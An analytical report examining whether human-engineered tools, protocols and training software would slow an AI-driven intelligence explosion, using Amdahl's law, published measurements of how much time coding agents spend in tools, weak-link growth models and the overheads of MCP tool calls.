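# Would human-engineered infrastructure bottleneck an intelligence explosion?

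## The claim, and what counts as infrastructure

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research themselves and speed it up so much that years of advances arrive in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become a practical question because AI companies now use AI systems for most of their programming and a growing part of their research. One view is that infrastructure people built for people would slow an explosion down: the protocols, programming interfaces, development tools, training software and hand-designed model architectures that AI research runs on. The opposing view is that computing power, data and the difficulty of finding better algorithms would determine the speed of progress, and that this infrastructure is a minor obstacle that capable AI would soon remove.

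### One pass of the development loop

Google DeepMind (2025) reports a small but complete example of AI improving AI. Its agent AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini models to search for better programs. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications, which Gemini relies on heavily, into smaller ones. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps of such a search, with the same agent applied to encryption code. A programmer first writes instructions for the task, an initial version of the code, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then draws earlier programs from a database and prompts from a pool, and a language model proposes changes to the code. A compiler translates each candidate into a form the chip can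 run. The evaluator scores the results, and only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database for use in the next round. In the Gemini case, the winning code was used to train Gemini, the family of models that powers AlphaEvolve.

People made nearly everything on this path except the proposed change. They wrote the instructions, the seed code and the evaluator. They also designed the programming language, the compiler, Gemini's architecture, the search procedure for selecting which candidates to keep, and the training software that incorporated the winning candidate.

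Everyday machine-learning research looks more mundane. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), coding agents follow a written list of routine steps to develop medical AI models for clinicians. The agent checks the current state of the code in git, the standard program for tracking changes, then edits the training script, records the edit and launches a run. It then searches the log for the score. If there is no score, the run has crashed, and the agent reads the last fifty lines of the log to find the error and tries to fix it. It keeps changes that work. The agent must send all output to a file, because the output would otherwise flood its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Each experiment also has a time limit, which excludes start-up and evaluation and so leaves out some of the waiting that the infrastructure claim is about.

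In the DeepMind example, a 23% speed-up of one operation cut total training time by 1%, so that operation took up only about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have become only about 5% shorter. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle in computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, describes the same effect in an organisation. As AI wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

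### Good's argument and the software version of it

The original argument is short. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws out the step that Good left implicit, which is repetition: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. (How long each round takes matters a good deal too.)

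Good treats design as a purely intellectual activity. The infrastructure claim is an objection to that premise, because designing a modern AI system also means compiling code, running it and measuring the results, all with software that somebody made. Even a brilliant idea for a training method is worth little until somebody has run it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible routes to an intelligence explosion, advances in hardware (more or better chips) and advances in software (the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research). Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrates on software because software allows quick feedback. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better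 hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as one that needs no additional hardware, and examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI could do all of AI research. Human-engineered infrastructure matters most in this scenario, because every gain has to come from software, and people designed most of the software that exists.

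### Three kinds of infrastructure

"Infrastructure" covers things that differ a lot in how hard they are to change.

**Interfaces and tools** are what an agent uses to act: the command line, compilers, git, test suites, web services and the protocols that connect them. Many belong to outsiders, and thousands of organisations may depend on the same one.

**Training and serving software** spreads a training run over thousands of chips, schedules jobs and runs the finished model for users. A lab usually controls its own copy. This software can be fragile. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag.

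**Architectures and scaffolds** shape the AI system itself. An architecture is the design of the neural network. According to Anthropic, all current frontier models use the Transformer architecture. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly divides an agent into its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), its workflow and the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. People design most of the assets and the workflow, although an agent may write much of its own memory. But in this scheme, an agent's own experience can update any of the three. An update counts as an improvement only if the agent then performs better than it did before under comparable conditions. Researchers in this field already treat a good deal of infrastructure as something for the AI to revise.

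This report doesn't count chips, data centres and power stations as infrastructure, although they are human-engineered and the ordinary meaning of the word includes them. The rival view is that compute sets the pace, so counting chips as infrastructure would make the two sides agree by definition. The distinction is also practical, because an agent can already rewrite a training script, but however clever it is, it can't pour concrete or expand a chip factory by editing a file.

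Architectures are also hard to classify, because a better architecture is itself an algorithmic advance. Forethought lists both architectures and scaffolding among the software improvements that could feed an explosion. If progress stalled because the Transformer had reached its limits, someone could say that a hand-designed architecture was the bottleneck, which fits the infrastructure claim, or that better algorithms had become hard to find, which fits the rival view. Anthropic's account includes a scenario of this kind, in which the trend stalls until somebody finds a replacement for the Transformer, and nothing in it shows which description is right.

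So part of the dispute is about definitions. The remaining, more practical questions are which human-built parts slow the development loop, by how much, and whether AI can replace them before they become bottlenecks.

### The claim in four premises

The infrastructure claim has no standard statement, so readers have to piece it together from scattered remarks. One is a warning about slow tools from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Another, in Anthropic's account, is that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources". Either side could cite that remark, since "resources" presumably includes compute.

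*Open Cyberspace*, a manifesto, comes closest to stating the claim explicitly. It says that a "rigid, human-engineered cyberspace" would be the bottleneck of an intelligence explosion, and attributes the bottleneck to "legacy infrastructure and static APIs" (an API, or application programming interface, is the fixed set of requests one program accepts from another). The manifesto gives no measurements, and it is about a future web of billions of interacting agents, not a lab training its next model. It also counts the physical computing stack as human-engineered infrastructure, which mixes the two views that need separating. The team behind it has an interest in the claim, since the project's page, *The Future of Human Civilization & Post-Civilization Hinges on Cyberspace*, describes a small, largely self-funded group building decentralised infrastructure for AI. The claim could still be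 true, but the case for it has to come from other sources.

Put as strongly as possible, it needs four premises:

1. AI research runs through human-built infrastructure.
2. That infrastructure takes up a large share of the development loop.
3. People and AI together cannot improve it as fast as the AI that uses it improves.
4. No other limit binds sooner.

The first is hard to deny given either of the loops above. The second has to be measured, and the answer will vary with the work. An agent that fixes small bugs may spend much of its time waiting for tools, while an agent that launches a week-long training run spends much of its time waiting for the chips to finish the run.

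The claim depends mostly on the third premise, because slow infrastructure is only a temporary obstacle if AI can rebuild it. For example, when training jobs crashed at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated the flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days. This is a single incident, chosen by the company that sells the model, but it shows AI repairing the kind of software that is supposed to hold it back.

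Shared infrastructure is a better case for the premise. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion code changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic reports, it was receiving 275 million a week, and GitHub's chief operating officer spoke of "pushing incredibly hard" on capacity. No AI lab can redesign GitHub by itself. But the example is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of capacity is partly a shortage of servers, which count as compute, and a lab in a hurry could move its own code elsewhere. The third premise is most plausible where many parties must agree on a change and nobody can bypass them.

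The fourth premise compares infrastructure with other constraints. Infrastructure could be slow, important and hard to fix, but compute or data could still run out first and limit progress instead.

### The frictions that researchers list

Chan and colleagues name at least four frictions that push against an intelligence explosion:

- Diminishing returns. Easy discoveries come first, so the same rate of progress takes more and more research. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work.
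- Limits on compute and data. Researchers need chips for experiments and data for training, and slow growth in either could slow software progress.
- Hard-to-automate tasks. A few jobs that AI does badly could hold up all the rest.
- Time-intensive processes. Some steps take long whoever does them, and the main example is a training run, which can last three months or more.

The authors think AI could overcome these frictions, with varying confidence. Estimates of the returns to research effort mostly favour acceleration, the evidence on compute is mixed, and the authors report no direct evidence on time-intensive processes.

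Infrastructure design is not on the list. One likely reason is that the paper counts code and processes among the things software advances improve, and so treats most infrastructure as something the loop produces. Infrastructure design could still underlie any of the four items on the list.

Infrastructure fits most naturally under time-intensive processes. Compiling, start-up and slow test suites take time however clever the agent is, and the length of a training run depends partly on the software that runs it. AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in training time came from improving that software. The same 1% could equally go under compute, since badly written training software looks from the outside like a shortage of chips, and a lab that trains its model in 99% of the time has chips left over for something else.

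Tasks that are hard to automate are trickier to classify. Some are hard for AI because the interface assumes a person, such as a form that needs a human signature or a program that works only with a mouse. Others are hard because the work is messy. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up less of the staff's time as AI takes it over. He thinks long, messy tasks could lag by many years. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether a better interface would help. If an agent would choose the wrong research direction through any interface, its tools are not the cause.

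Diminishing returns could hide an infrastructure problem only in the case of architectures, where gains get harder to find as a design nears its limits. Whether that counts as an infrastructure problem again depends on how "infrastructure" is defined.

### One-time gains and growth gains

An improvement to infrastructure can speed up research once (a one-time gain) or on every pass through the loop of AI improving AI (a growth gain). Even a large one-time gain may do little for an intelligence explosion.

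Suppose a lab's research speed starts at 1 and rises by 10% with each pass, and that every pass takes the same time. Better tools could double the starting speed without changing the 10% gain, while some other change could raise only the gain per pass, to 20%.

| Passes completed | No change | Speed doubled once | 20% per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 38.3 |

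The doubling is much more valuable than the growth gain at first. The two are equal by the eighth pass, and by the twentieth the growth gain is nearly three times as valuable.

The same reasoning applies to bad infrastructure. If clumsy tools keep the lab in this example at half speed, it runs about seven passes late, which delays the explosion but doesn't stop it. A step of fixed length is more serious. If a tenth of each pass's current time is waiting that nobody can shorten, the loop can never run more than ten times as fast as it does now, however good the AI becomes. To prevent an explosion, infrastructure would have to impose a limit like this or reduce the gain per pass.

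AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication cut training time by 1%, which was a one-time gain. The operation took only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could save another 1% only a few more times. For a growth gain, the agent would have to find a similar saving elsewhere in the training software on each later pass. Ten such passes would cut training time by just under 10%.

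## How slow tools limit a fast agent

The second premise of the infrastructure claim is that human-built infrastructure takes up a large share of the development loop. Jeff Dean argued for something close to this at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. According to Computer Weekly (2026), he said that programmers rarely worry about how long a C compiler takes to start, but that such delays become serious when the user is an agent working 50 times faster than a person. He estimated that without rebuilt tools, even an infinitely fast model would finish the work only two or three times sooner.

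Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made much the same point at the conference. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he says that agents will use Excel, Photoshop and chip-design software, all designed for people, and that all of it now has to be "super-accelerated". Huang has a commercial interest in this claim, since Nvidia sells the chips that would accelerate the software. But Dean's argument is simple enough to check with arithmetic.

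### The arithmetic behind Dean's estimate

Take an agent's running time on some task as 1. A fraction t of it, the tool share, passes outside the model, in tools, start-up and waiting. The model itself accounts for the remaining 1 − t. If the model becomes s times faster and the tools stay as they are, the task takes t + (1 − t)/s. That gives Amdahl's law in its usual form:

speed-up = 1 / (t + (1 − t)/s)

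As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/t but never exceeds it, because t stays the same. Dean's two- or threefold gain therefore corresponds to a tool share between a third and a half.

Tools that programmers hardly notice can take up much of an agent's time because the agent does everything else 50 times faster. Suppose a programmer spends 2% of the working day waiting for tools. The agent finishes the other 98% in just under 2% of a day but waits just as long for the tools, so it spends about half its time waiting. If the programmer waits for only 1% of the day, the agent waits for about a third of its time. Dean's two figures are therefore consistent if people spend 1–2% of their time waiting for tools.

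The ceiling in this example is less restrictive than it sounds, because the two- or threefold gain is relative to an agent that is already very fast. In the 2% case, the agent already works 25 times as fast as the programmer. An infinitely fast agent would work 50 times as fast as the programmer, fitting four years of work into a month. In the 1% case, the limit is 100 times human speed. Slow tools like these could hold an agent far below its potential and still leave plenty of room for an intelligence explosion, at least in work that consists of thinking and short tool calls.

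The ceiling limits the value of ever faster models, since most of the gain comes early. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, describe how OpenAI went from models that produced about 65 tokens (word fragments) per second to a coding model that reached 1,000. Dally said at GTC that he could see fairly large models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. Suppose an agent has a tool share of 39% at 65 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second, it works 2.3 times as fast. At 20,000, it works about 2.6 times as fast, so a further twentyfold increase in model speed makes the agent only about 10% faster.

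### How much time agents spend in tools

Five research groups published timings of agents between November 2025 and September 2026. Their figures for the tool share range from 2% to 89%.

Coding is the measured task most similar to AI research. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three coding benchmarks. The agents' model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, ran remotely, and their tools ran on a cloud machine with 24 virtual processors. Tools took 39% of the time on average, so an infinitely fast model would make the agents 2.6 times as fast, which is within Dean's range.

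In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a wider range across three open-source agent programs, OpenHands, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. They ran each with a Qwen model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, on software engineering, command-line work and research reports. Tools took between 13% and 48% of the time, so unless the tools get faster, the overall speedup is limited to between 7.7 and 2.1 times. The scaffold took up to another 9% of the time. The length of a single tool call varied by several orders of magnitude, so a few slow calls can account for much of the waiting.

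In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also counted the time before the agent starts work. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 144 times on bug-fixing tasks, using two small models. Each run used a container, a sealed-off copy of the software environment the task needs. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, and running the tools took 13–24%. Together, startup and tools took 55–60%, and on that basis an infinitely fast model would less than double the agent's speed.

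Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models on two H100s. Tools took 2–4% of the time on a set of data-analysis tasks, up to 18% on software engineering and command-line tasks, and up to 29% on general research questions, where the agent has to search the web.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest shares of time spent on tools. Searching a 115-gigabyte collection of documents took 81–89% of one agent's time, and a chemistry agent spent 85–88% of its time computing the shapes of heavy molecules. A better language model hardly speeds up agents like these.

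| Measurement | Model and hardware | Tool share | Limit on speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, document search | Small models, two machines | 81–89% | 1.2–1.1 |
| Raj and colleagues, coding | Small models, slower GPU | 25–38% | 4.0–2.6 |
| Raj and colleagues, coding | Small models, faster GPU | up to 65% | 1.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, bug fixing with start-up | Claude Haiku 4.5 remotely, GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU | 55–60% | 1.8–1.7 |
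| Zheng and colleagues, bug fixing without start-up | The same | 20% (Haiku), 35% (GLM) | 5.1, 2.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues, five kinds of task | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, two H100s | 2–29% | 50–3.4 |
| Park and colleagues, coding, command line, reports | Qwen3.6-35B, one H100 | 13–48% | 7.7–2.1 |
| Choi and colleagues, coding | Gemini 3 Flash remotely, 24 virtual processors | 39% | 2.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, questions about documents | The same | 62% | 1.6 |

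Each limit in the table is one divided by the tool share. Most of the shares are averages, and individual tasks can differ widely from them. In the bug-fixing runs, the tool share excluding start-up ranged from 0% to 86%.

### Why the figures differ

The figures differ partly because the groups counted different things as tool time. Whether they included start-up makes the biggest difference, as the two rows for bug fixing show. Choi and colleagues found that local tools took only 10.5% of the time in web-search tasks, but that waiting for outside web services took another 49%. The calculated speedup from an infinitely fast model is about ninefold if tool time includes only local tools, but less than twofold if it also includes waiting, as it does in the definition used here.

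Yuan and colleagues arguably overcount tool time, because their logs record a tool call when Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent. On the web-research tasks, these calls lasted between five and fifteen minutes on average, depending on the model. Much of that time must have been spent running a language model, so a faster model would shorten the calls.

The tools' share of the running time depends just as much on the speed of the model. Raj and colleagues ran the same work on two machines, one with a much faster GPU. In a mathematics agent that sends calculations to an outside service, the model took 88% of the time on the slower machine and 77% on the faster one, so the remainder rose from 12% to 23%. If the tools took equally long on both machines, Amdahl's law implies that the model ran about 2.2 times faster on the second. A faster model also explains the coding agent's increase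 from at most 38% to as much as 65%.

This probably explains why two of the groups got different results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Yuan and colleagues measured a tool share of at most 18%, while Park and colleagues measured 48% for Hermes Agent. The groups used different scaffolds, but they also used different models. Park and colleagues' Qwen model is quick because it activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models activate all of their roughly 30 billion.

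So a low tool share can mean that the model is slow. The possible speed-up is large because the agent takes longer to begin with, and the fastest possible finishing time is the same either way. The tool share describes one pairing of model and tools, and it will rise as models get faster unless the tools improve too.

None of the groups measured an agent doing AI research, and none used the largest models of the time. Larger models usually produce text more slowly, which lowers the share of time spent on tool calls, but research often involves much longer calls, which raises it. The figures support the second premise for ordinary programming, where tool calls typically take about a third of the time, but applying these figures to a frontier lab requires a good deal of guesswork.

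### Overhead and useful work

Much of the tool time is necessary work, though the ceiling counts all of it as waste. In Zheng and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, running tests took up roughly 60% of the tool time with Haiku and 45% with GLM. An agent runs tests to find out whether its change works, and it would need to know that even with a better interface. People designed the test suite, but most of the time it takes is spent running the program being tested.

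Most of the start-up time, by contrast, went to work that does nothing to fix a bug. The container software had to reassign the ownership of files in images that averaged 3.5 gigabytes. Without any start-up, the tasks would have finished 1.4 to 1.9 times faster even with the same model, and the maximum further speedup from a faster model would have risen from below 2 to between 2.9 and 5.1. An agent also starts up only once per task. The tasks in this experiment lasted about six minutes with Haiku and eleven with GLM, so a start-up of a few minutes took up a large share of the total time. It would be a tiny share of a task that lasts all day.

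Tool time also depends on how good the model is. Amdahl's law covers a model that does the same things faster, but a more capable model also does different things. Zheng and colleagues found that in 85% to 97% of the runs, the agent at some point ran the same test at least three times in a row. These retries took 7% of the total time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. In a more extreme case, recorded by Yuan and colleagues, Gemma with its reasoning mode off tried to edit files 2,757 times in one set of tasks and failed 95% of the time. It averaged 109 rounds of tool calls per task, compared with 18 when reasoning was on. An agent that gets its edits right the first time spends less time in tools, even if the tools stay the same.

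A faster model can also make the tools slower. Choi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded coding sessions with the model's responses at different speeds, while new requests kept arriving at a steady rate. When the tools shared two processor cores, a model that answered three times faster made the agents 1.5 times faster, because the tool calls bunched together and competed for the processors. With eight cores, the same change made the agents 2.6 times faster. The software was identical, so the difference came entirely from hardware, which counts as compute here. When tools take up a large share of an agent's time on a small machine, the cause may therefore be a shortage of processors rather than badly designed tools.

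Infrastructure and compute are even easier to confuse in AI research, where a training run counts as a tool call. A research agent could easily spend 95% of its time in "tools" while the chips do useful work throughout. Making the model infinitely fast would then barely speed up the research, as Dean's argument predicts, but the limit would be research compute, not badly designed infrastructure.

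### Many agents at once

Dean's ceiling applies to how soon one agent finishes one task. A lab has many agents, and while one waits for a test suite, the chips that run the model can serve another. If every agent spends half its time waiting, the lab can keep the same chips busy by running twice as many agents. Waiting delays each task, but it needn't reduce how many tasks the lab completes in a day.

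This works well up to a point, but waiting agents still take up memory and their tools still need processors. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory could hold only 32 to 64 of their agents if it reserved each one's peak memory, even though the average agent used less than a seventh of a processor core. An agent's context also normally stays in GPU memory so that the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. Park and colleagues found that 25 gigabytes of this memory could hold over 176 ordinary requests but only 40 from agents, whose contexts are much longer.

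Going over the limit slows the agents down. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on their two GPUs from 15 to 20, the contexts no longer fitted. The share of context that the model could reuse fell from 99% to 17%, and each agent's speed fell from 30 to 17 tokens per second. At full load, the 20 agents together would have produced about a quarter less text than the 15.

Tools can run into similar trouble when requests arrive faster. Choi and colleagues increased the rate of incoming requests twelvefold and measured how much longer each one took. On one coding benchmark, the time didn't noticeably change. On another, which involves fixing bugs in real software projects, it rose 2.4-fold because the processors were full. On a third, it rose 6.4-fold because of the disk. A lab can solve all of these problems by buying more memory, processors and disks, so they count as limits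 on compute.

Money doesn't as easily remove the limits on parallel research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers speed up progress only as far as the research can be divided into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time. Some experiments also have to run in order, because the result of one determines which to run next. A delay in one experiment then holds up the next, and running more agents in parallel doesn't shorten the wait.

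Slow tools limit an agent most on long chains of short steps that each depend on the last, such as tracking down a bug. They limit broad searches much less, because a lab that wants to try 500 variations of a training method can start them all at once.

### What happens when the tools improve

Dean's estimate assumes that the tools stay as they are, but he expected them to change. He argued that they need redesigning, and said that coding tools were already changing and office software would have to follow.

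If the tools become k times faster, the task takes t/k + (1 − t)/s, and the limit on the agent's speedup rises from 1/t to k/t. For the 39% tool share that Choi and colleagues measured in coding, tools that are ten times faster raise the limit from 2.6 to 26. If the tools and the model keep getting faster at the same rate, there is no limit, because the tool share stays at 39% and the agent speeds up as fast as the model does. A large tool share at one moment is therefore weak evidence of a lasting bottleneck.

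OpenAI ran into this bottleneck and removed a good part of it. Yu and Nathan explain that when models produced 65 tokens per second, the model was the slowest step, so the time OpenAI's servers spent checking and preparing each request was barely noticeable. With a model fifteen times faster, this overhead became the main delay. The servers were reprocessing the whole conversation every time an agent sent a request. The engineers first trimmed the existing system, which wasn't enough. They then used a WebSocket connection that stayed open for the whole task, so the agent had to send only what was new. The WebSocket version took two months to build, and together with related changes it made agents about 40% faster from start to finish.

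An engineer produced the first prototype by leaving one of OpenAI's Codex coding agents running overnight. This is a small example of AI rebuilding the infrastructure that slows it down, which can't happen fast enough according to the claim's third premise. But people still chose the final design, and OpenAI controlled both the service and Codex, which used it. A change that required outside software makers to agree would presumably have taken longer.

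Other improvements don't require redesigning the tools. On a machine with six cores for tools, Choi and colleagues cut the average time a mixed set of agents took by 32% by giving more of the processors to the agents that needed them and limiting how many document searches ran at once. Limiting simultaneous tool calls in the same way made bug-fixing agents almost three times slower, so a person or an agent has to choose the remedy to suit the work. Huang describes Nvidia's Vera processor as built to run single tasks as fast as possible, because a slow tool leaves much more expensive GPUs idle.

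Making every tool ten times faster would still be difficult. Engineers can remove nearly all the time wasted on start-up and on repeatedly checking old messages, but a test suite that has to run a large program is harder to shorten, except by splitting it across more machines. The first few doublings of tool speed should therefore be easy, and later ones should depend increasingly on compute.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

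The argument so far covers steps that computers can do, but slowly. Economists extend it to steps that AI can't do at all, which people still have to do at human speed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Human review of AI-written code is also a weak link.

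Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a formula. In its simplest version, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so the exponent inside the sum is negative. A task with very large output therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and the tasks with the least output contribute the most. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

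Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is ½, making the exponent −1, and each task counts in proportion to the time it takes. The formula then becomes the one for agents and tools. The limit is very different for other values of σ. With a tool share of 39%, it is 2.6 when σ is ½ but about 43 when σ is 0.8. A σ of 0.8 would fit an agent that can often avoid a slow tool, for example by reading the code more carefully instead of running a test. How far AI researchers can make such substitutions is a large, separate question.

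Jones and Tonetti also look at how much weak links have mattered in the past. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving machines into new tasks. If AI research works the same way, making a model faster at writing code matters much less than getting it to take over the next job that people still do. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

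They forecast that annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. In a more extreme scenario, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060, meaning that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Even then, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone.

These dates are for the entire American economy, which includes a lot of physical work. AI research is a much narrower set of tasks, most of them done on a computer, so its last weak links could disappear decades before the economy's. But they could also be slow to disappear, if they are tasks like choosing which research direction is worth a month of a data centre's time.

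Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) respond to the weak-link argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that these don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their model, better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

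Despite their different headlines, both papers allow for an intelligence explosion, and in both it depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on decades of American economic data, while Davidson and colleagues use the recent record of AI, which is shorter but more relevant to AI research. The assumed pace matters a lot. If the part of the work that AI can't speed up starts at 39% and halves every year, the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 2.6 to about 20 in three years. If that part shrinks by a tenth every year, the ceiling takes more than six years to double.

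## Protocols and programming interfaces

The third premise of the infrastructure claim is that people and AI together can't improve infrastructure as fast as the AI that uses it improves. Interfaces are a good test of this premise because changing one often requires the consent of whoever is at the other end. The owner of an API decides which requests it accepts. A protocol is a set of communication rules that anybody can build to, such as HTTP, which specifies how a browser requests a web page from a server. An essay from the publisher O'Reilly quotes the writer Venkatesh Rao, who calls an API an "engineered agreement" that one dominant party enforces and a protocol an "engineered argument" that has to persuade people.

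The main protocol for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains that developers previously had to write a separate connection for every pairing of an agent with a service. Connecting 20 agents to 50 services that way takes 1,000 connections, while a shared protocol needs only 70, one for each agent and each service. MCP spread quickly for a protocol, and *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division as adopters by the end of 2025.

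### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* uses the example of a service that files support tickets. A call to it goes like this:

1. The scaffold loads a description of the tool into the model's context. It gives the tool's name and the fields a request can contain, including a title, a priority with four permitted values and a due date.
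2. The model writes a request, which consists of the tool's name and values for the fields it wants to fill in.
3. The scaffold sends the request to the service, which files the ticket and replies in a fixed format.
4. The scaffold copies the reply into the context, where the model reads it before choosing its next step.

The first step uses tokens even if the agent never uses the tool. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent begins any work. The company had seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens before it optimised its own setup. Many scaffolds also resend the descriptions with every request. According to *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code sends about 29,000 tokens of descriptions each time, and 44,000 to 65,000 when MCP services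 are attached. Leaving out the irrelevant tools saved 392,000 tokens over a session of twelve requests.

The fourth step takes time because every intermediate result passes through the model. Suppose an agent has to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. The model reads the transcript in the reply to its first request, then writes it out again in its second. Anthropic estimates that this adds 50,000 tokens. If the model has to write half of them at 65 tokens per second, the copying takes more than six minutes, while an ordinary program would finish it almost instantly.

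Calls also fail, and Anthropic reports that the most common errors are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the fields incorrectly. Two tools may have nearly identical names, or a description may list the due date as text without giving the format. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding a few sample requests to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated requests from 72% to 90%.

### Writing code instead of making calls

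Letting the agent write a program that calls the tools fixes much of this. In Anthropic's example, a manager wants to know which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary calls, the agent requests each person's expenses separately, and over 2,000 items end up in its context. It can instead write a short script that fetches all the expenses at once, adds them up and prints only the names of the two or three people who overspent. Agents can also look up tool descriptions when they need them instead of loading them all in advance.

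The advertised token savings vary a lot. Anthropic gives an example in which 150,000 tokens fall to 2,000, a 98.7% reduction, but this is an illustration and the company gives no measurement method. On complex research tasks, the company measured a drop from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran a more careful test, choosing the comparisons and statistical analysis before seeing the results. Three open models each did 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools, such as billing, calendar and chat services, first with ordinary tool calls and then by writing code. Rai later repeated the code version without telling the models the format of each tool's replies.

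| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with ordinary calls | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
| Success with code | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Success with code, reply formats left out | 97.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |
| Tokens saved by code | 84% | 70% | 90% |
| Median time, ordinary calls | 4.9 s | 5.7 s | 6.2 s |
| Median time, code | 3.6 s | 6.4 s | 4.6 s |

Token use fell much more than running time. Qwen and Nemotron used 84% and 90% fewer tokens but finished only about a quarter sooner, and Gemma became slightly slower. Most of the tokens saved were probably in tool descriptions, and a model reads tokens much faster than it generates new ones. The bloated descriptions therefore cost money and take up context, but account for only a small part of the delay that matters for an intelligence explosion.

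In the third row of the table, the interface was made worse by leaving out the reply formats. This lowered Nemotron's score by 39.5 percentage points and Gemma's by 22.7, but lowered the score of Qwen, the most successful of the three, by only 1.7. Anthropic's internal tests of looking up tools on demand show a similar pattern across model generations. The better interface raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%, though Opus 4.5 also had less room to improve. If this pattern holds more widely, a bad interface matters less as models get better, even if nobody repairs it.

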